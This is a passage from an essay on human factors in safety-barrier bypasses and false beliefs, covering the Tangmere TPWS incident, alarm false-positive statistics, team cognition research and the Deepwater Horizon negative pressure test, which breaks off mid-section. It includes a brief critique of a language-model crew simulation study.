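On Tangmere, both systems applied the brakes through the same electrically controlled air valve. A small hand-operated valve called the AWS isolating cock was near the floor behind the driver's seat. Opening it locked the air valve so that neither system could apply the brakes. The cock was meant for use when, for example, AWS was faulty or another locomotive was pulling Tangmere. If a crew only opened the cock, the horn and the indicators for both systems kept working normally.

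The cock was named only for AWS, and the cab had a separate switch for isolating TPWS, so a driver could easily conclude that opening the cock would leave TPWS working.

Tangmere was travelling at 59 mph when it passed a track magnet that triggered an AWS warning for a temporary speed limit. The cab was noisy, and the driver was leaning out of the side window because exhaust and condensation blocked his view through the windscreen. He took 4.1 seconds to press the button, so AWS applied the brakes.

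The speed limit was 85 mph, but the train was not allowed to exceed 75 mph anywhere, so the driver did not need to slow down for it. The rules still required him to stop after any AWS brake application and call the signaller. Instead, he indicated to the fireman, who stoked the boiler, that AWS had applied the brakes, and expected him to open the isolating cock. The fireman crossed the cab and opened it. The brakes came off about 12 seconds after AWS had applied them, when the train had slowed by only 8 mph.

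During those 12 seconds, AWS gave a second warning, for a yellow signal that meant the next signal might be red. The driver pressed the button within half a second, but thought there had been only one warning, for the speed limit. His attention was inside the cab, and he did not see the signal.

According to *Dangerous occurrence at Wootton Bassett junction*, RAIB's interim account of its investigation, the train approached the red signal just over a minute after AWS had applied the brakes. About 350 metres before the signal, it was travelling at around 53 mph when it passed a TPWS sensor set to 45 mph. TPWS correctly triggered a brake demand, but the brakes did not apply because the cock was still open. The driver was at most about 230 metres from the red signal when he saw it, too late to stop.

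RAIB calculated that if the crew had not disabled TPWS, the train would still have passed the signal, but by about 420 metres instead of 550. It would have blocked part of the junction but stopped short of the track that the Swansea train had used, so the two trains could not have collided.

### Did the crew know that they had disabled TPWS?

RAIB reports witness evidence that neither the driver nor the fireman "fully understood" that opening the cock would also disable TPWS. RAIB suggests this may be partly why they saw little risk in opening it. The word "fully" allows for partial knowledge, and RAIB does not identify the witnesses. If the witnesses were the driver and fireman themselves, they had good reason to play down what they had known.

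The crew did know that they were breaking a rule. The driver had correctly answered questions about AWS brake applications in his last rule book test, and witness evidence confirmed that he understood he had to stop. He kept going because a steam train takes a long time to get moving again and he expected that stopping would delay other trains. Afterwards, while the driver was calling the signaller, the fireman closed the cock on his own initiative. He might have known that it should not have been open, but we can't tell from this whether he knew it had disabled TPWS.

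The Office of Rail and Road (ORR), which enforces railway safety law, took a harsher view. When it announced the charges, ORR alleged "intentional misuse" of TPWS and said that the driver had told a colleague to turn it off. The driver and his employer, West Coast Railways, pleaded guilty, and ORR repeated that he had given this instruction. According to ORR (2016), the court gave the driver a four-month suspended prison sentence and fined the company £200,000.

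The driver's guilty plea does not establish what he believed. He meant the fireman to open the cock, but ORR's published statements do not show that he knew this would turn off TPWS, as it did. RAIB, whose purpose was to explain the event without assigning blame, examined the crew's understanding more closely. Its account is the better guide to what the driver believed, but it relies on what people said after the event.

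When he opened the cock, the driver probably knew that this would stop AWS from braking the train but not, if the witnesses were right, that it would also disable TPWS. The case therefore falls between a knowing violation and a reasonable mistake.

There is better evidence that the driver held a separate false belief about the signal. Just after the train stopped, he told the signaller by radio that the previous signal had been green. The signalling equipment had recorded it as yellow, and tests found no fault. Accident investigators seldom have a recording, made within minutes of the event, of what someone believed. The driver presumably thought the line ahead was clear, but he formed this belief while the brakes were being released, so it cannot explain his decision to release them.

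### How common was the practice on Tangmere?

RAIB concluded that using the cock to release the brakes had "almost certainly" become accepted practice among some of the locomotive's crews. Some witnesses denied this. Others' estimates of how often it happened ranged from almost every journey to two or three times in several years.

The data recorder gives some independent support. West Coast Railways had downloads from only three other days when Tangmere had run on the main line, because it did not check the recordings routinely. On two of those days, crews had used the cock to override AWS while carrying passengers, once on one day and twice on the other. RAIB could not tell whether the three days were typical, because nobody knew why the company had saved those recordings.

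Earlier on the day of the incident, under a different driver, people in Tangmere's cab had also opened the cock twice to release the brakes in the depot at Bristol. The fireman on duty the first time said he had opened it because the driver asked him to, but the driver did not remember asking. By the second time, the fireman of the Southend train had taken over. The driver said someone then opened the cock without his permission, but he could not recall who. Opening the cock did not depend on one driver's habits, and a crew could evidently do it without much discussion.

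Crews on Tangmere dealt with an unusual number of AWS brake applications. The warning horn was rated at between 90 and 95 decibels, but cab noise on a similar locomotive reached 91 decibels when it was working hard. The restorers had added a flashing orange light because drivers could not always hear the horn, but a driver leaning out of the window could miss that too. Many of the brake applications therefore happened only because the driver had missed a warning.

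Before TPWS, older drivers had also been able to cancel an AWS brake application at any time without stopping or telling the signaller. The rule book did not require them to stop until 2008. Tangmere's driver had more than 50 years on the railway and had retired from full-time main-line work in 2007. He knew the new rule, but for most of his career he could cancel an AWS brake application without stopping.

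This evidence shows that the practice was common, but not that the false belief behind it was common. RAIB does not report how many of the other crews knew that the cock also disabled TPWS. On one of the recorded days, a crew apparently ran Tangmere for a short time with both systems fully isolated, which would also have turned off the TPWS indicators. That crew had less reason to think TPWS was still working, and some crews may have known that they were disabling it.

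### Doncaster: a bypass without the misunderstanding

Seven months later, on 2 October 2015, another West Coast Railways crew interfered with TPWS on a different locomotive near Doncaster. The locomotive was slowly pushing an empty coach past a signal, which turned red when the coach went by. The driver should have switched TPWS off temporarily for this movement, as crews normally did to avoid spurious trips, but he forgot, so TPWS applied the brakes as the locomotive passed the signal.

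The driver shut off the steam and called the signaller. The radio was behind him, so he had his back to the controls. While he was talking, the fireman turned the protection equipment off and on again, which reset it and cancelled the brake command. The fireman then released the brakes and opened the regulator, the locomotive's throttle. About 40 seconds after TPWS had acted, the train was free to move. The driver felt it moving and stopped it at once.

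The fireman admitted to RAIB that he knew he should not have tried to bypass TPWS and said he did it to save time. He may well have been right that there was no danger, since the signal had turned red because of his own train. But the driver was still asking the signaller for permission to continue. Nothing in RAIB's account suggests that the fireman misunderstood the equipment, so this was a knowing violation.

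The two incidents involved the same company and much the same motive. The Tangmere crew might have opened the cock even if they had known that it disabled TPWS, since the Doncaster fireman was willing to override TPWS itself. Their misunderstanding probably made the decision easier, but the wish to avoid a delay could have been enough.

### Sterigenics: the gas wash

At a Sterigenics plant in Ontario, California, the false belief was about the hazard itself. The plant sterilised medical products with ethylene oxide, a gas that can burn and explode. The US Chemical Safety Board, a federal agency, investigated an explosion that injured four workers there on 19 August 2004.

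Sterilisation took place in a sealed chamber. Before anyone opened it, the control system ran a series of gas washes, each of which removed more of the ethylene oxide by drawing out gas and letting in other gas to dilute what was left. This protected people at the door and the equipment downstream, where a pollution control device called an oxidiser burned the remaining ethylene oxide. The oxidiser could handle a weak mixture safely, but a strong one could explode.

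Maintenance staff believed that the chamber did not contain an explosive amount of gas, so they obtained approval to override the control system and skip the washes. They were wrong, and the gas exploded when it reached the oxidiser.

The staff knew that they were skipping the washes. This would have done no harm if the chamber had held as little gas as they believed. The approval was meant to be a further check, but an approver who relies on the word of the people requesting an override adds no new information about the gas. Only measuring the gas or running the washes could have protected against the mistake.

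### Comparing the beliefs

The people in these cases differed in how much protection they thought they were giving up. The technicians at Buncefield thought they were giving up none, because they believed the switch would work if needed. Tangmere's crew knew that AWS could no longer brake the train, but apparently not that TPWS was also disabled. The staff at Sterigenics knew which step they were leaving out and thought it was unnecessary on this occasion.

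A rule requiring permission for a bypass would therefore have worked differently in each case. It could not have caught the mistake at Buncefield, because nobody there would have thought to ask for permission. On Tangmere, the rules already required the driver to stop and call the signaller, and they might have discussed TPWS while talking about the cock. At Sterigenics, the staff asked for permission and received it.

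The beliefs also differed in how soon they could do harm. A mistake about a switch can go unnoticed until the switch is needed, and the switch on tank 912 had been in place for 17 months when the tank overflowed. On Tangmere, a crew could open the cock on many journeys without finding out that TPWS was off, because the train met no red signal that would have tested it. At Sterigenics, the mistake could do harm at once because the danger was already in the chamber when the staff skipped the washes.

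## Why does a false belief about a barrier form and last?

People learn most of what they know about a barrier during ordinary shifts, when there is no hazard for it to stop, so a false belief about it can fit their experience for years. The belief may start as a guess about why a rule exists, then gain support from false alarms and harmless bypasses. Eventually, bypassing the barrier can become so familiar that the crew no longer sees it as breaking a rule.

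### Limits taught without their reasons

A trainer can save time by giving operators a limit, such as never filling a tank above 9.5 metres, without explaining the reason for it. The tank is just as safe as long as everyone obeys, but an operator who doesn't know the reason will probably guess one from what they can see. Nobody had explained to the operators at Chernobyl that the emergency shutdown depended on the reactivity margin. They knew only that the margin helped them control the power distribution.

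The missing reason matters when someone wants to make an exception to the limit. In the solvent tank example, an operator who knows that the gauge can read 20 centimetres low has a reason to refuse. An operator who thinks the limit protects a vent filter will consider only whether finishing the delivery is worth a morning of cleaning.

Experience can then seem to confirm the guess. Designers usually set a threshold short of the point where harm begins, so going slightly over it has no visible effect. If the crew fills the tank to 9.7 metres on the gauge, the true level is at most 9.9 metres and nothing spills. After doing this a hundred times, they may reasonably conclude that the limit is cautious, but they still don't know why. They could then fill to 9.9 metres on a day when the gauge reads low.

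### Why a good alarm can be wrong most of the time

Spurious trips give people a different reason to discount a barrier. Suppose a demand occurs in one shift out of 1,000, and an alarm catches 99% of demands but also sounds falsely in 2% of quiet shifts. Over 100,000 shifts, the alarm will sound for about 99 of the 100 demands and in about 1,998 of the 99,900 quiet shifts. Only 99 of the 2,097 alarms, about 4.7%, are real.

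The alarm in this example is a good detector, but most of its alarms are false because there are so many quiet shifts in which it can sound by mistake. Catching every demand would raise the share of real alarms to only 4.8%, while cutting false alarms from 2% of quiet shifts to 0.2% would raise it to 33%. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often give mostly false warnings.

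An operator who says that the alarm is nearly always false is therefore right, but is wrong to conclude that it can be ignored. A demand is about 47 times as likely when the alarm sounds as on an average shift, and the chance of a demand without an alarm is only about 1 in 98,000. But someone who works 200 shifts a year would hear about four alarms in that time, and a real one only about once in five years. The chance that their first ten alarms are all false is about 62%.

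The calculation assumes constant rates, at most one alarm per shift, and nothing except the alarm itself to help the operator tell a real one from a false one. The 62% figure also assumes that each alarm is independent of the last. In a real plant, one faulty sensor can cause a series of false alarms, and an operator who recognises the fault may be right to discount them.

The psychologists Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley, in *Humans and Automation* (1997), call the neglect or underuse of automation "disuse". They write that false alarms commonly cause it, and that these often occur because designers chose the alarm threshold without considering how rare the hazard was. Ignoring a working alarm and disconnecting it are both disuse, though only disconnecting it bypasses a barrier.

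Distrust of automation can also be justified. *Human-Factors and Automation-Related Accidents in the Railway Industry* (Ahmadi Rad, Lefsrud and colleagues, 2021) describes a 1996 accident at Shady Grove, near Washington, DC. Trains were overrunning stations on icy track, and a driver asked to turn off his train's automatic speed control, but the request was denied. His train entered the station too fast and hit a stationary train because the automatic braking had not been designed for those conditions. The driver had good reason to doubt the system, although people later debated whether manual control would have prevented the collision.

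### What experiments on false alarms found

The cry-wolf effect is a weaker or slower response to warnings after false alarms. Shlomo Breznitz studied it by threatening volunteers with an electric shock. In one version, three warnings led up to the shock over three minutes, and participants could protect themselves at any time before it came. Most who did so acted as soon as the first warning began.

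Breznitz thought that when people decide how to respond to a warning might explain how fear and protective action are related. People who decide early have little to go on except the warning itself and their experience of previous warnings, so they may make up their minds before they can learn whether this warning is different.

In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) measured how often people respond to alarms of known reliability. They gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25%, 50% or 75% were real. About 90% of the students matched their response rate to the share of real alarms, so when a quarter of the alarms were real, they responded to roughly a quarter of them. The other 10% or so took an all-or-none approach.

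Matching the response rate to the share of alarms that are real is risky when missing a real alarm can do serious harm. A person who responds to a quarter of the alarms, and cannot tell which are real, will miss three quarters of the real ones. In the plant with 4.7% real alarms, the same habit would mean responding to about one alarm in 21. That percentage is well outside the range that Bliss and colleagues tested, and the seriousness of the hazard might change people's behaviour. In the dissertation behind the paper, *The Cry-Wolf Phenomenon* (1993), Bliss reports that the alarm's urgency and the difficulty of the main task had only modest effects on responses.

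An alarm can also fail by staying silent during a hazard. *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (Dixon, Wickens and McCarley, 2006) compared the effects of such misses with those of false alarms. In the experiment, 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. The gauge left its safe range in half of the 80 scored trials, and the students had to report this as quickly as possible.

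One group of students had no alarm, and a second had a perfect one. The third group's alarm caught all 40 failures but also sounded in 32 of the 40 trials without a failure. The fourth group's alarm never sounded falsely but missed 32 of the 40 failures. The students with imperfect alarms knew which kind of error to expect.

False alarms slowed responses more than missed failures did. Students whose alarm gave false alarms took 1.91 seconds on average to respond, compared with 0.88 seconds for those whose alarm missed failures, 0.82 seconds for those without an alarm and 0.42 seconds for those with a perfect one. The students who had false alarms also detected failures less accurately than those without an alarm.

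But the students agreed with 93% of the correct alarms, so they were not simply ignoring them. Dixon and colleagues think they took longer because they checked the gauge first. Even so, they wrongly accepted about a third of the false alarms.

The false alarms also seem to have affected what the students did when the alarm was silent. Their alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have ignored the gauge until the alarm sounded. But even while it was silent, they controlled the joystick worse than the group with the perfect alarm, which suggests that they kept looking at the gauge.

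Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people may come to see the whole device as prone to error and not distinguish false alarms from misses. If so, the students had formed a small false mental model of the alarm. An operator who thought this way about a safety cut-off might expect it to fail in an emergency too, and so see less risk in bypassing it. Dixon and colleagues also offer less worrying explanations, such as that the frequent alarms were distracting.

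Results differ on whether false alarms harm a person's other work. In *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, student pilots did a task similar to flying while a display warned them of nearby aircraft. As the display became more prone to false alarms, the pilots complied with its warnings less, and their performance on the flying task improved. Ignoring an alarm that is often false may therefore bring an immediate benefit by leaving more attention for other work.

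These experiments measured how people respond to warnings, not whether they would disable the warning device. Failures were also far more common than in most real plants, and Dixon's students saw after every trial whether they had responded correctly. The experiments support the idea that false alarms reduce trust, but the claim that distrust leads operators to bypass a barrier is an inference.

### Why air traffic controllers did not ignore real alerts

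Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) found no such loss of response among air traffic controllers at work. Some investigators had partly blamed the cry-wolf effect for aircraft collisions, so in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* they examined the flight tracks around 495 alerts warning controllers that two aircraft might come too close together. They judged 45% of the alerts to be false, with a range of 28% to 58% between control centres.

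At air traffic control centres with more false alerts, controllers left more alerts unanswered. But there was no evidence that they ignored more of the real alerts or responded to them more slowly. Often a controller had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alerts did not need substantial changes to reduce false alerts.

The share of false alarms cannot explain why these results differ from Dixon's. His false-alarm group heard 72 alarms, of which 32 (44%) were false, almost the same proportion as in air traffic control.

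A more likely explanation is that controllers had other information. They were already watching the aircraft, so they could often recognise a false alert quickly and act on a real conflict before the system reacted to it. Dixon's students could check their gauge, but reading it took effort and took them away from the joystick. Wickens and colleagues found that when a conflict was hard to visualise, controllers relied more on the alerting system but complied less with its alerts. The controllers were also trained professionals responsible for real aircraft, while the students were paid $9 an hour plus a bonus.

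The field study could also have missed an effect. Its conference version, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), describes data from only five centres, which may have differed in many ways besides their false alert rates. Even at the best centre, 28% of alerts were false, so the study could not show how controllers would behave if almost every alert were real. If false alerts slowed controllers equally at all five centres, comparing the centres would not reveal it.

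It is also hard to tell from records which alerts were useless. *Human factors analysis of safety alerts in air traffic control* (Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, 2007) found that controllers did not respond to most of the alerts examined, many of which were very brief. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts and 91% of low-altitude warnings at en route centres were nuisances. The estimate relied partly on whether and when controllers responded, so a real alert that a controller wrongly ignored could look like a nuisance.

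False alerts can be much more common than in the American data. According to *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024), experts reviewed 315 conflict alerts from a West African control system over 11 months and classified 313 as false. A controller there could work for months without hearing a real one. Controllers might start to disregard alerts, according to the study, especially if different kinds of alarm sound the same. Wickens's results are of limited reassurance here because none of the centres he studied had a false-alert rate close to this.

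Staff are less able to judge an alarm when it is their main source of information. In a 2009 collision on the Washington Metro that killed nine people, a faulty track circuit prevented the control system from detecting a stopped train. The US National Transportation Safety Board, as quoted by Ahmadi Rad and colleagues, concluded that operators could not have been expected to notice the danger because the system routinely generated so many track circuit alarms. Unlike air traffic controllers, who can see two aircraft on a screen, the Metro operators had no easy way to pick out the alarm that mattered.

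A correct alarm may also lose its effect. In the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train collision in London, which killed 31 people, a driver passed a red signal after acknowledging the warning horn. The same horn sounded for yellow and red signals. Ahmadi Rad and colleagues report evidence that he cancelled it out of habit after passing several yellow signals. He had qualified only two weeks earlier and had never met a red signal at that point in training. Every horn had been correct, but experience had taught him he could cancel it and keep going.

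### How much does a clean record prove?

When demands are rare, a bypass almost always goes well. Suppose a crew has bypassed a barrier 100 times without a demand. If the chance of a demand is *p* for each bypass, the chance of 100 bypasses without one is (1 − *p*)^100, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3%. A higher *p* would make that record even less likely, so statisticians would say with 95% confidence that *p* is no more than about 3%.

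At a 3% hazard, the barrier would be needed during about one bypass in 33, which most crews would consider unacceptable if it protected them from an explosion. The 3% is an upper limit, so the true hazard may be far smaller, but the crew cannot determine that from the clean record alone.

If the true chance of a demand is 1 in 1,000 per bypass, the chance of 100 uneventful bypasses is 0.999^100, or about 90%. A crew would probably see the same clean record whether the chance of a demand was 1 in 1,000 or 1 in a million. To show with 95% confidence that the chance was no more than 1 in 1,000, they would need about 3,000 uneventful bypasses, more than many people could complete in a career.

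Separate crews can also have good records while their organisation runs a large risk. If ten crews each bypass the barrier 100 times, there is about a 63% chance that at least one meets a demand. On average, nine of the ten can still truthfully say that the practice has never caused them trouble.

These figures hold only if every bypass carries the same risk, the bypasses are independent, and the crew would notice a demand. Real bypasses may meet none of these conditions. A crew can learn little about bypassing a barrier in a storm from a hundred bypasses in calm weather. Another barrier may also handle a demand without the crew noticing, so the crew counts that bypass as uneventful. In both cases the record is even weaker evidence than the calculation suggests.

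### Practical drift and the normalisation of deviance

When bypassing a barrier saves time and causes no harm, people tend to do it again. Scott Snook, who studied how American fighter jets shot down two US Army helicopters over Iraq in 1994, called the wider process practical drift. He defined it as the "slow steady uncoupling of local practice from written procedure" (quoted in Williams and Yampolskiy, 2021, *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*).

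In their summary, drift begins when operators and managers adjust their work to be more efficient. This causes little trouble while different parts of the organisation can work fairly independently. But an emergency or an unusual operation may suddenly require them to coordinate, and people are unprepared because they no longer work as the written procedures describe.

A protective barrier can weaken without everyone knowing when one group drops a check that another still relies on. The supervisor in the tank example followed the rules himself, but he had a false belief about the barriers because he didn't know the hourly checks had stopped when he signed a permit.

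The sociologist Diane Vaughan used the term "normalisation of deviance" for the process by which such departures come to seem acceptable. She studied NASA's decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986 after a seal in one of its booster rockets failed. Engineers had found damage to the seals after earlier flights, but the shuttles had returned safely, and NASA came to treat the damage as an acceptable risk. Each safe return seemed to support the decision to fly again, but it was weak evidence, as is a run of uneventful bypasses.

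Practical drift is a change in what people do, and normalisation is a change in how they see it. Together they may explain how a knowing violation can turn into a reasonable mistake. The first person to bypass a barrier may understand what protection they are giving up. After many uneventful shifts, that person may stop thinking about it, and a newcomer may learn the bypass as the normal way to do the job. This could have happened on the locomotive at Wootton Bassett, where opening the isolating cock had almost certainly become accepted practice, but investigators did not establish what most of its crews believed.

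Williams and Yampolskiy report that critics find one such explanation, disaster incubation theory, useful only in hindsight. This older theory holds that good safety records encourage complacency and that organisations move gradually towards the limits of acceptable behaviour. After an accident, an investigator can nearly always find some difference between the procedures and how the work was done. But many workplaces drift without having an accident, and some local practices are better than the rules they replace, so finding drift does not show that it caused the accident.

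## Why do colleagues fail to correct it?

To correct a false belief, a colleague has to know something the believer does not, say it, and be believed. People who work together have usually had the same training, read the same manual and watched the same displays, so they tend to be wrong about the same things. Someone who does have a doubt may keep quiet, or drop it when a more experienced colleague offers an explanation.

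### How much does a second person add?

Suppose an operator has 100 beliefs about how her plant works, and ten of them are wrong. Her colleague also has ten wrong beliefs. If they made their mistakes independently, they would have about one in common, and he could correct the other nine. But if eight of her mistakes come from a manual that he studied too, he has the same eight and can correct only about two.

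A colleague's agreement is weaker evidence than it seems if he and the operator learned from the same manual. Suppose each of them is right 90% of the time on yes-or-no questions, so they agree whenever both are wrong. If their mistakes are independent, the operator is right about 99% of the time when her colleague agrees with her. If eight in ten of each person's mistakes come from the shared manual, she is right only about 92% of the time when he agrees.

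A colleague is much better at catching slips than errors that come from a false belief he shares. He can see the operator reach for the wrong key, even though they had the same training. But when she deliberately turns a key for a reason they both accept, he sees nothing wrong.

### How one belief can defeat several barriers

Suppose a plant has three independent barriers, which fail on 1 in 10, 1 in 100 and 1 in 100 demands. All three fail together on 1 demand in 100,000. Now suppose that on 1 demand in 1,000 the crew holds a false belief that leads it to disable all three. The plant then has no working barrier on about 1 demand in 1,000, roughly a hundred times as often as before.

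This is a common-cause failure, and improving the barriers does little to prevent it:

| Situation | Demands that get through, per million |
|---|---|
| Three independent barriers, no shared false belief | 10 |
| The same barriers, with the false belief on 1 demand in 1,000 | 1,010 |
| Each barrier made ten times more reliable | 1,000 |
| A fourth barrier that fails on 1 demand in 10, which the belief also removes | 1,001 |
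| A colleague who catches the false belief half the time | 510 |

Each of the last three rows changes one thing from the second row. The colleague in the last row helps far more than the extra equipment, but only if he doesn't share the belief.

Engineers try to keep a single cause from disabling several barriers by separating cables, using different power supplies and buying sensors from different makers. None of this helps if the same people can switch everything off for the same reason. A safety calculation that counts a supervisor's signature as a further barrier is wrong if it treats the supervisor as independent of a crew that learned the plant from the same course.

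### Do teams that think alike perform better?

In *Measuring Shared Team Mental Models*, DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) combined 23 studies of 1,511 teams and found that teams with shared mental models performed better on average, however researchers had measured those models. *The Cognitive Underpinnings of Effective Teamwork*, their larger analysis from the same year, pooled 231 correlations from 65 studies of how teams organise their knowledge. Teams with better-organised knowledge performed better, even after the analysis allowed for how well they worked together and how motivated they were.

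These findings don't show that agreement is safe when the shared model is wrong. Researchers have mostly measured how similar members' models are, with less attention to what the models contain. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus quote a definition of shared mental models as knowledge that lets a team form "accurate explanations", which excludes a crew that agrees on something false. In most of these teams, when members agreed, their shared model was probably roughly correct.

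Two studies measured the similarity and accuracy of team members' mental models separately. In Lim and Klein's infantry study, both measures predicted assessors' ratings of team performance. Edwards and colleagues (2006) trained 83 pairs of people on a complex task for two weeks. Both measures were related to performance, but accuracy was the better predictor. Neither study gave a team a false belief about a protective device to see whether anyone would object.

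Members of a team can also know different things and keep track of who knows what, which psychologists call transactive memory. This should make it easier for one person to correct another. DeChurch and Mesmer-Magnus (2010) expected and found that such divided knowledge was more closely tied to performance than shared knowledge was. The update by Mesmer-Magnus, Niler and colleagues (2017), also called *The cognitive underpinnings of effective teamwork*, found that shared knowledge was more closely tied to performance, though divided knowledge was still more closely tied to how well teams worked together.

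Average performance may be a poor guide to the risk of thinking alike. A crew that thinks alike can save time on every shift, but a shared mistake about a barrier does harm only when the barrier is needed. A study that follows a team for a few weeks will probably record the time saved and miss the accident.

### What groups leave out of their discussions

Sometimes one member of a crew has the missing fact, but the crew never discusses it. In 1985 the psychologists Garold Stasser and William Titus asked groups of four students to choose the best of three candidates for student president. When every student had read all the information, 83% of the groups chose the best candidate, but fewer than a quarter did when each student had read only some of that candidate's good points.

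One reason is probability. For example, three operators may be deciding whether to restart a pump. All three know the same two reasons to go ahead, and each knows a different reason to stop. Together they know three reasons to stop, but each operator starts out knowing two reasons to go ahead and only one to stop.

Suppose three operators each have an independent 30% chance of mentioning any fact they know. A fact they all know has about a 66% chance of coming up, since any of them can mention it, compared with 30% for a fact only one of them knows. If each operator alone knows a different reason to stop, the chance that all three reasons come up is under 3%. The discussion can therefore favour what everyone already knew even if nobody is timid or dishonest.

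Later research supports the general pattern. Lu, Yuan and McLeod (2012) combined 65 studies and found that groups with divided information were eight times less likely to find the best answer than groups whose members all had all the information. *Teamwork doesn't just happen* (Grote and Kozlowski, 2023), a review of team research, reports a correlation of 0.42 between information sharing and team performance, which means that sharing accounts for about 18% of the variation in performance. Sharing may not cause all of that, since good teams may also talk more.

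In the experiments, the group always had the facts it needed. A crew with a shared false belief may be worse off. If nobody on the shift knows that the key disconnects the valve as well as the horn, even an open discussion won't reveal it.

### Crews fixed on a wrong diagnosis

Researchers call it fixation when people keep to a diagnosis that new evidence contradicts. In 1984 David Woods analysed how 23 experienced nuclear crews handled simulated emergencies. The crews noticed about half of their mistakes in carrying out plans but none of their wrong diagnoses, which were discovered only when someone from outside the crew looked at the situation afresh.

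A crew can keep a wrong diagnosis by explaining each odd reading separately. Suppose each of three odd readings has a 1 in 5 chance of occurring in a sound system. None is alarming alone, but if they are independent, the chance of seeing all three in a sound system is 1 in 125. If a leak would produce all three, a leak is a much better explanation. A crew that has already explained two may consider only the third. Someone who arrives later sees all three at once and has no earlier explanation to defend.

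Simulator crews expect something to go wrong, which should make them more suspicious than a crew on an ordinary night shift. But instructors choose the emergencies and can make them unusually misleading. The results are therefore better evidence that crews struggle to correct their own diagnoses than of how often they misdiagnose real events.

### Can language models stand in for a crew?

*TEAM-SimHRA* (Xiao, Tong and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to re-enact the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. In each simulation, three copies of the model played control-room staff, with instructions about their knowledge, rank and typical behaviour under stress. The program gave them the events in stages, and they discussed what to do. Another copy then scored the conversation on measures such as how long the crew took to reach a correct diagnosis and how far its members suppressed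 objections.

Of 50 runs, 42 produced usable scores, and 20 of those met all the criteria for resembling the real accident. In the successful Three Mile Island runs, the simulated crew took an average of 135 minutes to find the right diagnosis or action, compared with 138 in the real accident. Objections were scored as completely suppressed in all 42 usable runs.

The match in timing is much less impressive than it looks, because a hidden moderator intervened in the conversation. If a character solved the problem too early or challenged a superior too firmly, the moderator privately told it to behave more like the historical person it was playing. In trial runs without the moderator, the characters reached the correct diagnosis much sooner. Xiao and colleagues also based the pass criteria on the accidents, so a Three Mile Island run could pass only if the diagnosis took between 100 and 170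 minutes.

The simulation's role instructions also included deference to authority, so it isn't surprising that junior characters stayed silent. At Chernobyl, however, the staff did not know that the emergency shutdown depended on the reactivity margin, and operators who don't know about a danger have no reason to object. The simulation cannot show whether the real operators stayed silent out of fear or because they were unaware of the danger.

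The Three Mile Island cast leaves out Edward Frederick, the operator who throttled the emergency injection. All the runs used a single model, DeepSeek-V3.2, and Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that other models might behave differently. Their method might help people write training exercises, but it provides very little evidence about how people behave.

### Deepwater Horizon: two readings that disagreed

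On 20 April 2010, the drilling rig Deepwater Horizon exploded in the Gulf of Mexico. Eleven people died, and the oil spill was the worst in US history. A crew from the contractor Transocean had finished drilling the Macondo well for the oil company BP and was closing it temporarily so that another rig could prepare it for production.

Cement at the bottom of the well was supposed to keep oil and gas out. Heavy drilling mud filled the well and the riser, the wide pipe between the seabed and the rig, and its weight held the oil and gas back even if the cement leaked. Before the rig could leave, the crew had to replace much of the mud with lighter seawater. The well would then depend on the cement, backed up by the blowout preventer, a stack of valves on the seabed that the crew could close in an emergency.

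The negative pressure test was the only test that could show whether the cement would hold. The crew pumped seawater into the drill pipe, which ran down into the well, until it was full. They closed a rubber seal around the pipe in the blowout preventer so that the mud in the riser no longer pressed on the well. Then they opened the top of the pipe to release the pressure. The pressure would fall to zero and stay there if the cement was sound, but would rise again if something was getting into the well.

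Just before 17:00, the crew could not get the pressure below 260 pounds per square inch (psi), and when they closed the pipe it rose to 1,262 psi. They noticed fluid leaking down past the rubber seal, which seemed to explain the trouble, so they tightened the seal. On the next attempt the pressure fell to zero but climbed back to 773 psi before they released it again. After the third attempt it rose to 1,400 psi and stayed there, which the leaking seal could no longer explain.

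Don Vidrine, one of BP's two well site leaders on the rig, then had the crew repeat the test on the kill line, a narrower pipe that also ran from the rig down to the blowout preventer. The crew watched it for 30 minutes and saw no flow and no pressure. But the drill pipe still showed 1,400 psi. Both pipes opened into the same well, so they should have shown the same pressure.

The drill pipe reading was the correct one. The kill line was probably blocked by a thick fluid that the crew had pumped in to keep the mud and seawater apart. BP had made the fluid from leftover material designed to plug cracks in rock, partly to avoid paying to dispose of the leftovers onshore.

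### How did the "bladder effect" win acceptance?

At least six people discussed the 1,400 psi: Vidrine, his fellow well site leader Bob Kaluza, the trainee Lee Lambert, and three members of the Transocean crew. According to the BP men, Jason Anderson, who supervised the drill crew, called it a "bladder effect". He said heavy mud in the riser was pressing on the rubber seal, which was passing the pressure on to the well below. He reportedly added that this happened all the time, and the driller, Dewey Revette, said he had seen it before.

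Experts who later examined the idea knew of no such effect. The crew could also have ruled it out from what they had already seen. If the pressure had come only from the mud squeezing the fluid below the seal, it would not have returned once they released it. They had released it three times, and it had come back each time. Still, at about 19:55 the well site leaders declared the test a success, and the drill crew agreed.

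*Everything was fine* (Roberts, Flin and Cleland, 2015), a psychological analysis of the accident, argues that the crew expected the test to succeed. A different pressure test had succeeded that morning, although it could not test the cement at the bottom. The paper also points out that Anderson and Revette were experienced and well respected, which gave their explanation weight. Others may have lacked the technical knowledge to question it, or feared losing face if they did.

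The group also had little to check the explanation against. Neither company had a standard procedure for the test, and Transocean did not train its crews to interpret it. BP's instructions for the day did not state what pressures to expect or what would count as a failure. *Conditioning team cognition* (2023), a meta-analysis, found that a team's shared understanding matters most when structure, leadership and technology offer little support. That fits this crew, which had to judge the result without written criteria.

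Vidrine, Kaluza and one of BP's engineers all later described a successful test in terms of flow, without mentioning pressure. This is some of the best evidence that people on the BP side shared an incomplete mental model. To someone who thinks only flow matters, half an hour without flow from the kill line looks like proof that the test succeeded, and the pressure on the drill pipe becomes something to explain rather than a sign that the test failed.

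### Removing the mud

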